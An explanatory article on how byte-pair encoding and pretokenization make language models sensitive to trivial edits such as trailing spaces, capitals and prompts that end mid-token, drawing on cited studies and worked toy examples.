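# How tokenization makes language models sensitive to trivial changes in their input

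## How text becomes tokens, and what a tokenization artifact is

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT and Claude both run on language models. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into chunks called tokens and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model takes in these numbers instead of letters and predicts further numbers, which the tokenizer turns back into text. Converting text to tokens is called encoding, and converting tokens back to text is called decoding.

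A language model can give a different answer because of a change that a human reader would barely notice, such as a stray space at the end of a prompt, a capital letter or a typing error. Tokenization is a likely cause, since two strings that look nearly alike can turn into quite different lists of numbers. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), the written version of a lecture by Andrej Karpathy, traces much of the odd behaviour of language models to tokenization, including poor spelling, weak arithmetic and trouble with languages other than English. This is a strong claim about one preprocessing step, and judging it requires some knowledge of how that step works.

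### Building a vocabulary by hand

Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, compare ways of splitting the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." Splitting it into characters gives 36 tokens, and longer sequences take more computation to process. Splitting it into words gives only 7, but the vocabulary must then hold every word of the language, and it still has no entry for a newly coined word. Practical systems therefore give common words their own entries and break rarer ones into pieces such as "ing" or "pre".

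Developers usually choose the pieces with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which virtually all current large language models use, according to *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026). Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, which often had to translate words outside their fixed vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words. BPE starts with single characters or, in modern versions, with bytes, the 256 values from which computers build all characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and adds that unit to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants.

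A corpus of eleven words can illustrate this process. It contains ␣low five times, ␣led three times, ␣now twice and ␣fed once, where ␣ stands for a space. Its eight different characters (␣, d, e, f, l, n, o, w) get the numbers 0 to 7 in that order. The most frequent pair of adjacent characters is a space followed by l, which occurs eight times, five in ␣low and three in ␣led. The pair o and w occurs seven times, l and o five times, e and d four times, and every other pair less often. The first merge therefore joins the space to the l.

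| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | Its number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ␣ + l | 8 | ␣l | 8 |
| 2 | o + w | 7 | ow | 9 |
| 3 | ␣l + ow | 5 | ␣low | 10 |
| 4 | e + d | 4 | ed | 11 |

Before the first merge, l and o were adjacent five times. The merge makes every l in the corpus part of the unit ␣l, so l and o are never adjacent as separate units again. The vocabulary therefore gains a token for "low" with a space in front but never one for "low" without it.

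To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For ␣low, the first merge gives ␣l, o, w, the second gives ␣l, ow, and the third gives ␣low, which is encoded as [10]. Without the space, the first merge doesn't apply. The second gives l, ow, and the third doesn't apply because there is no ␣l, so the encoding is [4, 9]. The two strings differ by one character, but their encodings differ in length and have no numbers in common. The typo ␣lwo has a similar effect, producing three tokens, [8, 7, 6], instead of one.

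Real vocabularies behave the same way, but with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page shows that the tokenizer for GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, turns "Hello world" into [15496, 995] and the same words with a space in front into [18435, 995]. In an example from *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026), " together" may be a single token while "together" is split into "to" and "gether", as in the toy case.

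### Why the space travels with the next word

The toy corpus came already divided into words, each with its space in front. In a real tokenizer a separate step, pretokenization, does this before BPE counts anything. It cuts the text by fixed rules into pretokens, which are roughly words, numbers, runs of punctuation and runs of whitespace. BPE then works inside each pretoken separately, and no merge can cross from one into the next. As *TokEval* (2026) puts the consequence, a token can be at most one pretoken long. Common as it is, "New York" cannot be a token under such rules. (A few recent designs lift the restriction; most tokenizers in use keep it.)

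Without pretokenization, BPE would build tokens that straddle words. Karpathy and Turgutlu count the pairs in a paragraph of ordinary prose without pretokenizing it, and the most frequent pair is the letter e followed by a space, because so many English words end in e. Further merges would produce tokens that join word endings to spaces, and then to the beginnings of the words that tend to come next.

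GPT-2 introduced the practice of writing the rules as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, according to *SuperBPE* (2025). Schmidt and colleagues analyze the pattern for GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. It has seven alternatives, which the program tries in order at each position in the text. The two alternatives for words allow one optional leading character that is not a letter, digit or line break. This is usually a space, but it can also be an opening bracket, so "(can't" is one pretoken. Another alternative matches runs of whitespace but leaves the last space before a word to be grouped with that word. If two spaces separate "a" and "b", the first space is its own pretoken and the second is grouped with the "b". Digits can't take a leading character, so " 12" splits into a space and "12".

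Tokenizers attach spaces to words to keep the token sequence short. Decoding has to restore the spaces, so they must be somewhere in the sequence. If each space had its own token, a sentence made up mostly of one-token words would be nearly twice as long. Attaching the space to a neighbouring word adds no tokens. However, the vocabulary then needs two entries for the word, one with the space and one without, as Land and Meister explain.

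Whether the space is attached to the word before it or the word after it is closer to a convention. Sennrich and colleagues marked the end of each word with a special symbol after the last letter. The advantage of putting the space in front is that you can tell from a token's text whether it starts a new word (␣low) or may continue the current one (ow). But a word at the very start of a text, or straight after a line break, has no space before it, so it gets the vocabulary entry without the space or is split into different pieces.

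Some companies don't publish their rules. Anthropic has not released the pattern for its Claude models, so outsiders have inferred an approximation from the token counts its API returns. According to *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the reconstructions also attach a leading space to the following word, although the latest one does so only after certain characters. Land and Meister got the idea for a quite different scheme, which uses explicit markers at word boundaries, from reverse-engineering work on Claude. The leading-space rule is therefore safe to assume for the published tokenizers but less certain for the unpublished ones.

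### From numbers to vectors

The number of a token is only a label. GPT-2's "Hello" has the number 15496 and its " Hello" has 18435, and the distance between the two means nothing. What the model computes with is a vector, a list of ordinary numbers, which it looks up in a table with one entry per token. This vector is the token's embedding. In the notation of Phuong and Hutter, the table is a matrix W with one column for each of the N tokens in the vocabulary, and the embedding of token v is

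e = W[:, v],

that is, column v, copied out whole. The model then adds information about the token's position in the sequence, and everything after that happens to vectors. In the standard configuration of GPT-2 the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each embedding has 768 components, which makes about 38.6 million numbers in the table.

Training sets every token's vector. Nothing in the construction ties the vector for "Hello" to the vector for " Hello", or either of them to the letters H, e, l, l, o. If the two vectors end up alike, it is because the two tokens appear in similar surroundings in the training text. Land and Meister stress that each form is trained only on its own occurrences, so the rarer form of a common word can receive as little training as a rare string.

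Tokenization preserves the information in the text. OpenAI describes BPE as reversible and lossless in the documentation of its tokenizer library, and anyone who has the vocabulary list can recover the string "low" from the sequence [4, 9]. The model does not have the list, so it has to learn from usage whatever it needs to know about how tokens correspond to letters. How much of this correspondence a model learns is an open question.

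### The canonical tokenization

A tokenizer always produces the same token sequence for a given string, called the string's canonical tokenization. In the toy vocabulary, the canonical tokenization of ␣low is [10]. But [8, 9] also decodes to ␣low, since 8 stands for ␣l and 9 for ow. A sequence that decodes to the string but that the tokenizer would never produce for it is called non-canonical. All but very short strings have a great many non-canonical tokenizations.

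Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, give the definition in symbols. Let τ be the encoding function, from strings to token sequences, and κ the decoding function, from token sequences to strings. Decoding undoes encoding, so κ(τ(σ)) = σ for every string σ. The reverse does not hold in general. A token sequence δ is canonical exactly when it survives the round trip:

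τ(κ(δ)) = δ.

For [8, 9] the round trip goes through the string ␣low and comes back as [10], so the sequence fails.

Their examples from GPT-2 show that the canonical tokenization can differ from the one a person would pick. The vocabulary contains both "Th" and "ing", yet the canonical tokenization of "Thing" is "T" and "hing". BPE also doesn't always find the shortest encoding. "Thinging" could be two tokens, "Th" and "inging", but the tokenizer returns three. The outcome depends on the order of the merges, which depends on what was frequent in the corpus.

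Developers encode the whole training text with the tokenizer before training begins, so, as Vieira and colleagues point out, a non-canonical sequence will never occur in the training data, however much data there is. A sequence such as [8, 9] is therefore new to the model, even if the text it stands for is a common word.

### Three different things under one name

A tokenization artifact is a change in a model's behaviour caused by how the text was split into tokens rather than by its meaning. Researchers use this term, or similar ones, for three situations that require different evidence.

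Sometimes the same string is split into different tokens. *Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) uses "tokenizer artifacts" mainly for cases where a model receives one token sequence for a word and produces another for the same word. Typing a complete text into a chat window won't put a non-canonical split in the input, because the tokenizer always returns the canonical one. Non-canonical splits can arise when software assembles a prompt from separately encoded parts, when researchers create them on purpose, or when the model itself generates text. Comparing different splits of the same string is the best way to isolate the effect of tokenization, because the text is identical and its wording cannot explain any difference in behaviour.

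In daily use, people run into small edits that change many tokens, even though every token sequence involved is canonical. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 model splits "unbelievably" into "un", "belie" and "vably". In capitals the same word becomes six tokens, none of them among the original three. Neighbouring characters can also change how a string is tokenized, even when the string itself stays the same. In an example from *Debugging code world models* (2026), a program has to split a text at the separator "-.", which is a single token, number 14863, when it stands alone. The text "a-.-.b" contains the separator twice but token 14863 not at all, because BPE has joined the first full stop to the second hyphen. The problem with this class of edits is that they also change the text itself, so a model may respond differently for reasons that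 have nothing to do with tokens. For example, capitals can signal shouting, and a misspelling can signal a careless writer.

Other artifacts come from tokens that the model barely learned. These tokens got into the vocabulary but hardly appeared in the training text, so their embeddings stayed close to arbitrary. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused early GPT models to respond with unrelated text. The problem is the token's embedding rather than a difference between two splits, so it degrades the model's handling of any text that contains the token. An edit can still matter, because it may add the token to the sequence or remove it.

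These overlap in practice. An added space, for example, is a small edit that might also replace a well-trained token with a poorly trained one. But a finding about one doesn't carry over to the others, because a model could handle odd splits of a string perfectly and still fail on misspellings.

### The explanation as an argument

The suspicion that tokenization makes models oversensitive can now be stated in steps.

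1. A small edit to a text can change its token sequence greatly.
2. The model receives only token numbers, and it has a separately learned embedding for each.
3. Training does not fully teach the model which token sequences are equivalent.
4. So the model's output changes.

"Equivalent" has to cover both strict equivalence, as between two ways of splitting the same string into tokens, and equivalence for a given purpose. A sentence with a typing error, for example, is equivalent to the correct version only for purposes such as answering the question it contains.

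Testing whether small edits greatly change the tokens (1) requires only a tokenizer and pairs of strings, not a language model. The claim would be undermined if the edits that affect models mostly left the token sequence nearly unchanged. It may be weaker than it sounds, because merges cannot cross pretoken boundaries, so a wrong letter normally changes the tokens of only one word. In the GPT-2 example, the token for " world" is 995 both times. A misspelling in a prompt of a thousand tokens may turn one token into three and leave the other 999 unchanged. However, Schmidt and colleagues cite a finding that BPE typically encodes 75 to 90 percent of pretokens as single tokens. A misspelled word is rarely common enough to have its own token, so a typical typo splits a word that had been a single token into several.

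Ordinary models are built to receive only numbers with separate embeddings (2), so experiments can't refute that premise. Experiments could show that it hardly matters, for example if training moves the vectors for "Hello" and " Hello" to nearly the same place. Researchers can measure the distance between those vectors and test whether a simple classifier can recover a token's spelling from its vector. Other designs make the premise at least partly false. In one version of Land and Meister's scheme, "ash", "Ash" and "ASH" can share a single entry, with a small code in front for the capitals, and byte-level models have no learned vocabulary.

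The argument depends mostly on the claim that training leaves the equivalences partly unlearned (3). The absence of non-canonical sequences from the training data supports this claim, because a model gets no direct evidence that [8, 9] and [10] are the same word. But it gets plenty of indirect evidence. Web text is full of misspellings, odd capitals and words broken by hyphens, and "Hello" and " Hello" appear in similar contexts. How much a model learns from this indirect evidence is an empirical question.

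*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) calls the ideal tokenization invariance. A model, treated as a function f of token sequences, is invariant if f(t₁) = f(t₂) whenever t₁ and t₂ decode to the same string. *Broken Tokens* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving a model the same questions in the canonical split, in a random finer split, and with one token per character. Equal scores would be strong evidence against the premise that tokenization makes models sensitive to trivial changes. They would not be conclusive, because individual answers can change while the score stays the same, and the experiment doesn't test edits that alter the text.

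The last step (4) assumes that the change in tokens after an edit caused the change in the model's output. The cause might instead be the edited text itself, or patterns that the model learned from its training data and would have learned with any tokenizer. It would be evidence against tokenization as the cause if models that read bytes were just as sensitive to the same edits, if edits that break a word into six pieces did no more harm than edits that swap one token for another, or if models that differ only in their tokenizer all responded alike. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) makes the last comparison possible with fourteen models that share the same architecture, training data, training budget and starting values but each use a different tokenizer.

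An easier control is to keep the model and change the symbols. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) replaced the keywords of a programming language with characters from a rare script to test whether models could follow the altered rules. A rare character can split into several tokens, which might be enough to make a model fail. The researchers therefore prepared a second version in which every replacement was exactly one token for GPT-4o mini, the model under test. If the model also fails on that version, the splitting isn't the cause. Tokenization could still contribute, because the model may have barely learned the single token for an obscure symbol.

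## One word, several tokens: leading spaces and capital letters

Capital letters multiply the duplicate entries that leading spaces create, because BPE treats "H" and "h" as different characters. English words commonly appear in three capitalizations (hello, Hello, HELLO), each with or without a space in front, which makes six possible vocabulary entries per word. Land and Meister counted these forms in cl100k, the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens that GPT-4 uses. Of the 10,000 most frequent English words, cl100k stores 3,784 as single tokens. Those words have 4.2 forms each on average, and 771 of them have all six.

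In running text, most words follow a space and few are capitalized, so the lower-case form with a leading space is usually the most likely to become a single token, while rarer forms are often split into several. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, give the example of "dictionary" in the GPT tokenizer. The word is one token after a space, but is split into "d" and "ictionary" without one. The plural is split into " diction" and "aries" after a space, and into "d", "iction" and "aries" without one. Such cases are common. Land and Meister found 5,178 words in cl100k that are a single token either with or without a leading space, but several tokens, usually two, in the other form.

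In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) counted vocabulary entries that differ from another entry only in spacing, capitals or a plural "s". The share ranged from 35% of the vocabulary in the first two generations of Meta's Llama models to 46% in Claude 2.1. These near duplicates don't always represent the same word, because an entry without a leading space often serves as both a word and a word fragment. For example, the unspaced entry "he" can be the pronoun or part of "breathe".

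### How training relates the entries

Land and Meister describe "the", "The" and "THE" as separate and therefore unrelated entries. They are unrelated in an untrained model, where every embedding starts as random numbers, but training could still give them similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts.

Schäfer and colleagues tested this by duplicating every entry in a vocabulary of 16,000 and choosing between the two copies with equal probability at each occurrence in the training text. The model got no information about which tokens were copies of each other. The researchers then measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for two random vectors of this length. After training, the average was about 0.8, and it was higher for frequent tokens. They also trained the model further on a set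 of language-understanding tasks using only one copy from each pair. Its accuracy was 71% whether they tested it on those copies or on the others.

So a model can learn that two tokens are equivalent without access to their letters. But the natural duplicates in an ordinary vocabulary had an average similarity of only about 0.4. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in use, as with the two kinds of "he", or with "Now", which tends to start a sentence. Some may also come from too little training. In the coin-flip experiment, the rare twins had not moved as close together as the common ones, and *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) finds that the later part of training mostly refines the relationships between rare words.

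A similarity of 0.4 does not mean that the model has failed to connect the two forms, however. If every capitalized word lay the same step away from its lower-case form, the two vectors could be some distance apart and the model could still exploit the relationship. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025), in *Vocab Diet*, looked for such a step. They took all the pairs in a model's vocabulary that differ only in capitalization, such as "walk" and "Walk", subtracted the lower-case embedding from the capitalized one in each pair, and averaged the results:

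c = average of (e(Walk) − e(walk)) over all pairs.

They then added c to the embedding of a lower-case word and checked whether the model treated the sum as the capitalized word. They put the vector into a prompt that repeats a placeholder several times and recorded which word the model produced next. Llama 3 8B produced the right capitalized word for 80% of about 6,000 words, and for 89% when the researchers first passed the vector through the model's early layers. The method even worked for 72% of about 8,400 words whose capitalized form has no vocabulary entry of its own, so the model had never received that form as a single vector. Adding a prefix such as "un-" in the same way almost always failed. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, had already found a similar addition inside models that were capitalizing a word.

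It is therefore too strong to call the capitalized and lowercase forms of common words "unrelated". The evidence is thinner for leading spaces. Reif and colleagues used only tokens that begin with a space, because tokens without one can be fragments of words, so their result doesn't show whether a similar step connects "hello" and " hello".

### What an embedding contains of a word's spelling

Information about the letters in each token would give a model a general way to link different forms of a word, including forms that were rare in its training data. Researchers test for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. Kaushal and Mahowald trained probes to predict from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. They scored the probes by F1, which penalizes both false alarms and misses. A perfect probe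 scores 100, and guessing scores about 50. The probes scored 93.7 on embeddings from GPT-J, an openly released model from 2021, and 48.4 on random vectors. On embeddings from the smaller GPT-2, they scored 84.3.

It is less obvious how information about letters gets into the embeddings, since the model's input is tokens rather than letters. Grammar explains part of it. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with roughly 12% of words overall, so a probe can use a word's part of speech to guess whether it contains the letter. But probes given only grammatical information did far worse than those given GPT-J's embeddings. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that models also learn spelling from inconsistent tokenization. They estimate that a long word such as "dictionary", with all its forms and misspellings, appears in over 200 different tokenizations in a large sample of text. Learning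 the word's letters would be easier than learning each equivalence separately. In a small test with simple word vectors, randomly splitting 5% of words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, while splitting half of them lowered it to 62.3.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, later went beyond testing whether a letter is present and trained probes to predict the letter at a particular position in tokens of at least five letters. For three of their four models, the probes identified the first letter from the embedding more than 80% of the time, and accuracy fell with each later position. Yet the models could spell whole tokens, and Llama 3 8B did so correctly in 94% of cases when the prompt included a few examples. The letter information missing from the embedding appears in the model's internal layers, where probe accuracy jumps shortly before the middle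 of the network and is nearly perfect towards the end.

The two results are consistent if an embedding records fairly well which letters a token contains, and their order poorly. The model's later layers hold the rest of the spelling, and the model recovers it when the task is to spell. Recovering the spelling this way works less well than having the letters in the input. Hiraoka and Inui point out that models able to spell a word in full often fail to name one letter in it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that adding character information to the embeddings improves models on standard benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks have little to do with spelling, so ordinary embeddings seem to lack something useful.

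### Reassembling a word that was split

When " together" is one token and "together" is two, the second form has no single embedding to compare with the first. The model has to combine "to" and "gether" as it processes them. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama 2 7B does this. They artificially split 8,933 words that its tokenizer stores whole. Near the end of the network, they compared the model's internal vector at the last piece of each split word with its vector for the intact word.

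To find which parts of the model reassemble the word, the researchers copied internal values from a run in which reassembly succeeded into one in which it failed. Most of the reassembly happens very early, starting in the second of the model's 32 layers. In that layer, the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last. The feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, combines this signal with the last piece's own vector. In one test, where the paired words shared their last piece, as with "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", copying only that layer's attention output moved the failing run 53% of the way towards the other word.

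How well the model reassembles a split word depends heavily on the pieces. Given "ad" + "vanced", it predicted much the same continuations as for "advanced", such as "technology". Given "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word. In the fifth of splits that the model reassembled best, its most likely next token matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with only 24% in the worst fifth. The model probably has less trouble with "together" than these figures suggest, because the tokenizer always splits it into "to" + "gether" at the start of a line, which gives the model a chance to learn that split. Still, the figures show that the model can fail to understand a split form that shares most of its letters with a known token.

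### Boundary markers and case codes

If the duplicates cause harm, a tokenizer that avoids them should produce a better model. Developers have tried this before, as in TokenMonster, a tokenizer with codes for capitals, but few modern models use such schemes. Land and Meister's version changes pretokenization but not BPE itself. It adds three symbols to the basic alphabet: a boundary marker (written # here), a code for an initial capital (↑), and a code for a word entirely in capitals (⇑).

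The sentence "No means no. NO!" contains the word "no" in three forms. A standard tokenizer starts from the pretokens "No", " no" and " NO", which have separate vocabulary entries if they are frequent enough. The new scheme changes the sentence as follows, with ␣ again standing for a space.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original text | No␣means␣no.␣NO! |
| Place the markers | #No#␣#means#␣#no#.#␣#NO#! |
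| Remove single spaces between markers | #No##means##no#.##NO#! |
| Add case codes and put coded words in lower case | ↑#no##means##no#.#⇑#no#! |

Each word gets a marker on both sides. Punctuation gets one only on a side that borders a space, so the full stop has a marker on its right and the exclamation mark has none. The tokenizer then cuts the result into pretokens, each of which keeps its markers and any case code. The case codes go in at the same time as the markers, but the table shows them last to make the two changes easier to follow.

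Decoding reverses the process without losing information. Each pair of neighbouring markers becomes a space, even if a case code sits between them, the remaining markers disappear, and the codes restore the capitals. The encoded word has the form #no# in all three places, whether it follows a space, a quotation mark or nothing, so a single vocabulary entry can cover them all. Words in mixed case, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", don't fit either code and keep their capitals.

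The scheme removes every duplicate that differs only by a leading space, but it adds new ones. A word fragment can have a marker on its left, on its right, on both sides or on neither, so it can have four different entries. Land and Meister see this as partly an advantage, because "ing" at the end of a word means something different from "ing" in the middle. The case codes also remove fewer duplicates than the example suggests, because BPE merges a code with the word that follows it when the capitalized word is frequent. In Land and Meister's English BPE vocabulary, 37.4% of entries differed from another only in capitals under the standard scheme, and 33.6% did with the codes.

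### The cost of duplication

To see whether this helps, Land and Meister trained small language models of 298 million parameters in three languages, changing only the tokenizer within each language. They could not simply compare how well the models predict the next token, since the tokens differ. They used bits per byte, which divides the model's total surprise at a text by the length of the text in bytes:

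bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where B is the number of bytes in the text and p is the probability the model gave to each token tᵢ that actually came next. The number of bytes is the same whatever the tokenizer, so the figures are comparable within a language. Lower is better. The table gives the averages over three training runs for the vocabularies built with BPE.

| Language | Standard scheme | Markers on words only | Markers on words, punctuation and digits | The same with case codes |
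|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8853 | −0.96% | −0.60% | −0.68% |
| Russian | 0.5503 | −1.29% | −1.24% | −1.47% |
| Korean | 0.8543 | +0.04% | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The gains in English and Russian are statistically significant, but the differences in Korean are not. A second method of building the vocabulary gave the same pattern.

In language modelling, an improvement of around 1% in this kind of score can be equivalent to adding a good deal of training data. In the coin-flip experiment, Schäfer and colleagues found that a model with a fully duplicated vocabulary needs about 17% more data to reach the same performance. Duplication at the level found in real vocabularies was equivalent to losing about 10% of the data. They measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, and this lower level of duplication raised it from 21.9 to about 22.4. The average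 surprise itself rose by only 0.7%. The two studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is loose, but the English gain is about as large as one would expect if duplication wasted a tenth of the training data.

It is less certain that the markers helped by removing duplicates. Space duplicates made up 39% of the standard Korean vocabulary, 25% of the English one and 19% of the Russian one. If they were the main problem, Korean should have gained the most and Russian the least, but Russian gained the most and Korean the least. Land and Meister acknowledge that their markers both merge duplicate words and explicitly mark where each word begins and ends. The explicit boundaries may account for much of the gain. Land and Meister do not explain the Korean result.

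Schäfer and colleagues also tried directly merging natural duplicates in an existing vocabulary, and it made their models worse. Ignoring capitals raised perplexity from 21.50 to 21.87, and ignoring spaces raised it from 21.80 to 22.14. Adding one learned vector to mark the altered tokens recovered most of the lost performance but gave no clear gain over the original vocabulary. The markers probably did better partly because they unite only whole words, whereas Schäfer and colleagues merged the "he" of "breathe" with the pronoun. *Vocab Diet*, the 2026 version of Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz's work on capitalization, composes word forms from a base word and a shared vector for each kind of change. This freed 10 to 40% of the vocabulary with little effect on performance, which again suggests that separate entries for word forms are mostly unnecessary but not very harmful.

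Duplication therefore does little harm on average, at least in models of this size. But bits per byte doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to a particular edit. It is an average over ordinary text, where frequent words dominate and each form mostly appears in its usual place. In the coin-flip experiment, duplication hurt the prediction of rare tokens most. The average also gives almost no weight to unusual placements, such as a space at the end of a prompt or a missing space before an answer letter in a multiple-choice test. A model could score well on bits per byte and still perform badly in either case.

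### When a capital letter carries meaning

Capital letters sometimes change the meaning of a text, so not every effect they have on a model is a tokenization artifact. "Polish" and "polish" are different words, as are "US" and "us", and capitals can also show emphasis.

*Attention is Case-Sensitive* supports this objection with experiments on 13 models, nine of which handle only text. The researchers took benchmark questions and changed the capitalization of the correct answer, the surrounding text or both. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, writing the answer in capitals and the surrounding text in lower case increased the share of the model's attention on the answer by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating capitals (cOrReCt) increased attention by up to 2.77 points but reduced accuracy by up to 2.88 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop in accuracy from alternating capitals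 was almost 14 points.

Capitalizing the right answer improved accuracy, even though all-capital words often split into more tokens than lower-case ones. If splitting were the only effect, capitals should have made the answer harder to use. Instead, the models behaved as though they had learned from their training text that capitals mark what is important. The gains are no reason to write prompts in capitals, because the researchers had to know the right answer to emphasize it.

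*Attention is Case-Sensitive* also concludes that the effect is not a tokenizer artifact, since it appeared in all seven text models that answer directly and across three types of tokenizer. This conclusion is weaker, because all three types either give capitalized forms their own tokens or split them into pieces, and agreement among them cannot rule out a cause they share. Tokenization should also do the most damage to words in alternating capitals, because hardly any word is common enough in that form to have its own token. The paper suggests that alternating capitals make it harder for the model to extract meaning, which is compatible with heavy splitting. Emphasis may well explain the gains from capitals, and splitting may well explain much of the loss from alternating case.

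Land and Meister's case codes would allow a cleaner test. If BPE could not merge the codes with words, "no" and "NO" would share an embedding, and only the code in front would differ. If capitals still had an effect in such a model, separate entries for the word could not be the cause. The question may matter less in practice for some current models. In the study's two text models that reason in writing before they answer, changes of case typically moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

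## Prompts that end in the middle of a token

An extra space in the middle of a prompt usually changes the tokens of one word. At the end of a prompt it can do more harm, because the model has to continue from there. In *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that most robustness studies alter prompts at random positions. They found a large performance gap between prompts that end with a whole token and prompts that end with part of one, even when the two differed by only a few characters.

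When a model continues a text, software first encodes the prompt, and the model then adds tokens after it. The end of the prompt is therefore always the end of a token. This is harmless as long as

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) = encode(prompt + continuation),

where the plus sign joins two strings, or two token sequences, end to end. The toy vocabulary shows how the equation can fail. Suppose the prompt is ␣lo and the natural continuation is w. The tokenizer encodes the prompt as [8, 6] and the continuation as [7], which makes [8, 6, 7]. But it encodes the whole word ␣low as [10], a single token that spans the point where the prompt stopped. A model trained on this tokenizer's output has never met [8, 6, 7], so it will give w a low probability after [8, 6], however common the word is.

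*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the partial token problem. Others call it the prompt boundary problem or tokenization bias.

### A space at the end

Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, gave GPT-2 the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The most likely next token was " one" (ID 530), with a probability of 0.98, and the model completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king."

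They then added a space to the end of the prompt. The existing tokens stayed the same, and the tokenizer appended token 220, a space on its own. To complete the proverb, the model now had to produce "one" without a space, token 505, which had a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about two million times lower than before. The model continued with "ills of the world are seen" instead.

This happens because the tokenizer groups a space with the word that follows it. In the training text, a space token on its own therefore typically precedes something other than a word, such as more whitespace, so the model is unlikely to predict a word after it.

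Other models behave similarly. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, prompted a small StableLM model with "I read a book about" and got a normal continuation. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the model produced a crossed-out "the", then started again with "the history of the world". *Practical consequences of tokenization details* relays a blogger's observation that openly available models play chess much worse when the prompt's list of moves ends with a space.

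Vieira and colleagues define the problem with a test that does not refer to tokens. If two continuations begin with the same characters, moving those characters into the prompt should not change the ratio between the continuations' probabilities, because the complete texts stay the same. The continuations " one" and " ills", for example, both begin with a space. Moving that space into the prompt reversed their order in GPT-2, making "ills" more likely than "one", which is a clear tokenization artifact.

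### What a short token implies

Xu and colleagues give an example from Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The prompt is "natural language processin", and the obvious continuation is "g". The model assigns the finished string very different probabilities depending on how it is divided into tokens.

| Token sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| natural, language, processing | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| natural, language, process, in, g | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

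The single-token version is about 30 million times more likely. Much of that gap comes from the pieces "process" and "in", which the user has already typed. The continuation depends on the last step, where the model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002.

This low probability reflects a pattern in the training data, which one can write out as an inference:

1. If the text had contained "processing", the tokenizer would have produced a single token for it.
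2. The tokenizer produced "process" and "in".
3. So the word is not "processing", and the next letter is not "g".

This inference is sound for the text the model was trained on. It fails at the end of a prompt, where "in" is a separate token only because the user stopped typing. The model is in effect predicting what follows "processin" in texts that actually spell the word that way, for instance with an apostrophe in place of the "g".

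The model's own probabilities show how far off the prediction is. After "natural language", it gives the token " processing" a probability of 0.788 and the pair " process", "in" a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly every text that begins with "natural language processin" must arise in one of these two ways. The probability that the next letter is "g" should therefore be about

0.788 / (0.788 + 0.0000135) ≈ 0.99998,

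compared with the 0.002 that the usual procedure gives. (Methods that repair the problem exactly are based on this kind of calculation.)

Longer prompts can therefore make the right continuation less likely. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave " world" a probability of 0.03 after "Hello". After "Hello wor", it gave "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, 60 times lower.

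The weakest part of the general argument for blaming tokenization was the assumption that training leaves the model ignorant of which token sequences are equivalent. The partial token problem has a somewhat different source. The model has correctly learned that a short token rules out certain continuations, and a prompt that ends in the middle of a token breaks that pattern. Better training on the same data would not obviously help.

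Punctuation produces the same effect. Lundberg and Ribeiro prompted StableLM with the beginning of a web link, ending in "http:", and the model continued with a space before the two slashes, which makes the link invalid. In ordinary text, the tokenizer encodes "://" as one token, so a colon on its own is evidence that no slashes follow. Only one of five sampled continuations began with the slashes. When they removed the colon from the prompt, all five were in the right form. But ending the prompt at "http" biases the model against secure links, because "https" is also a single token.

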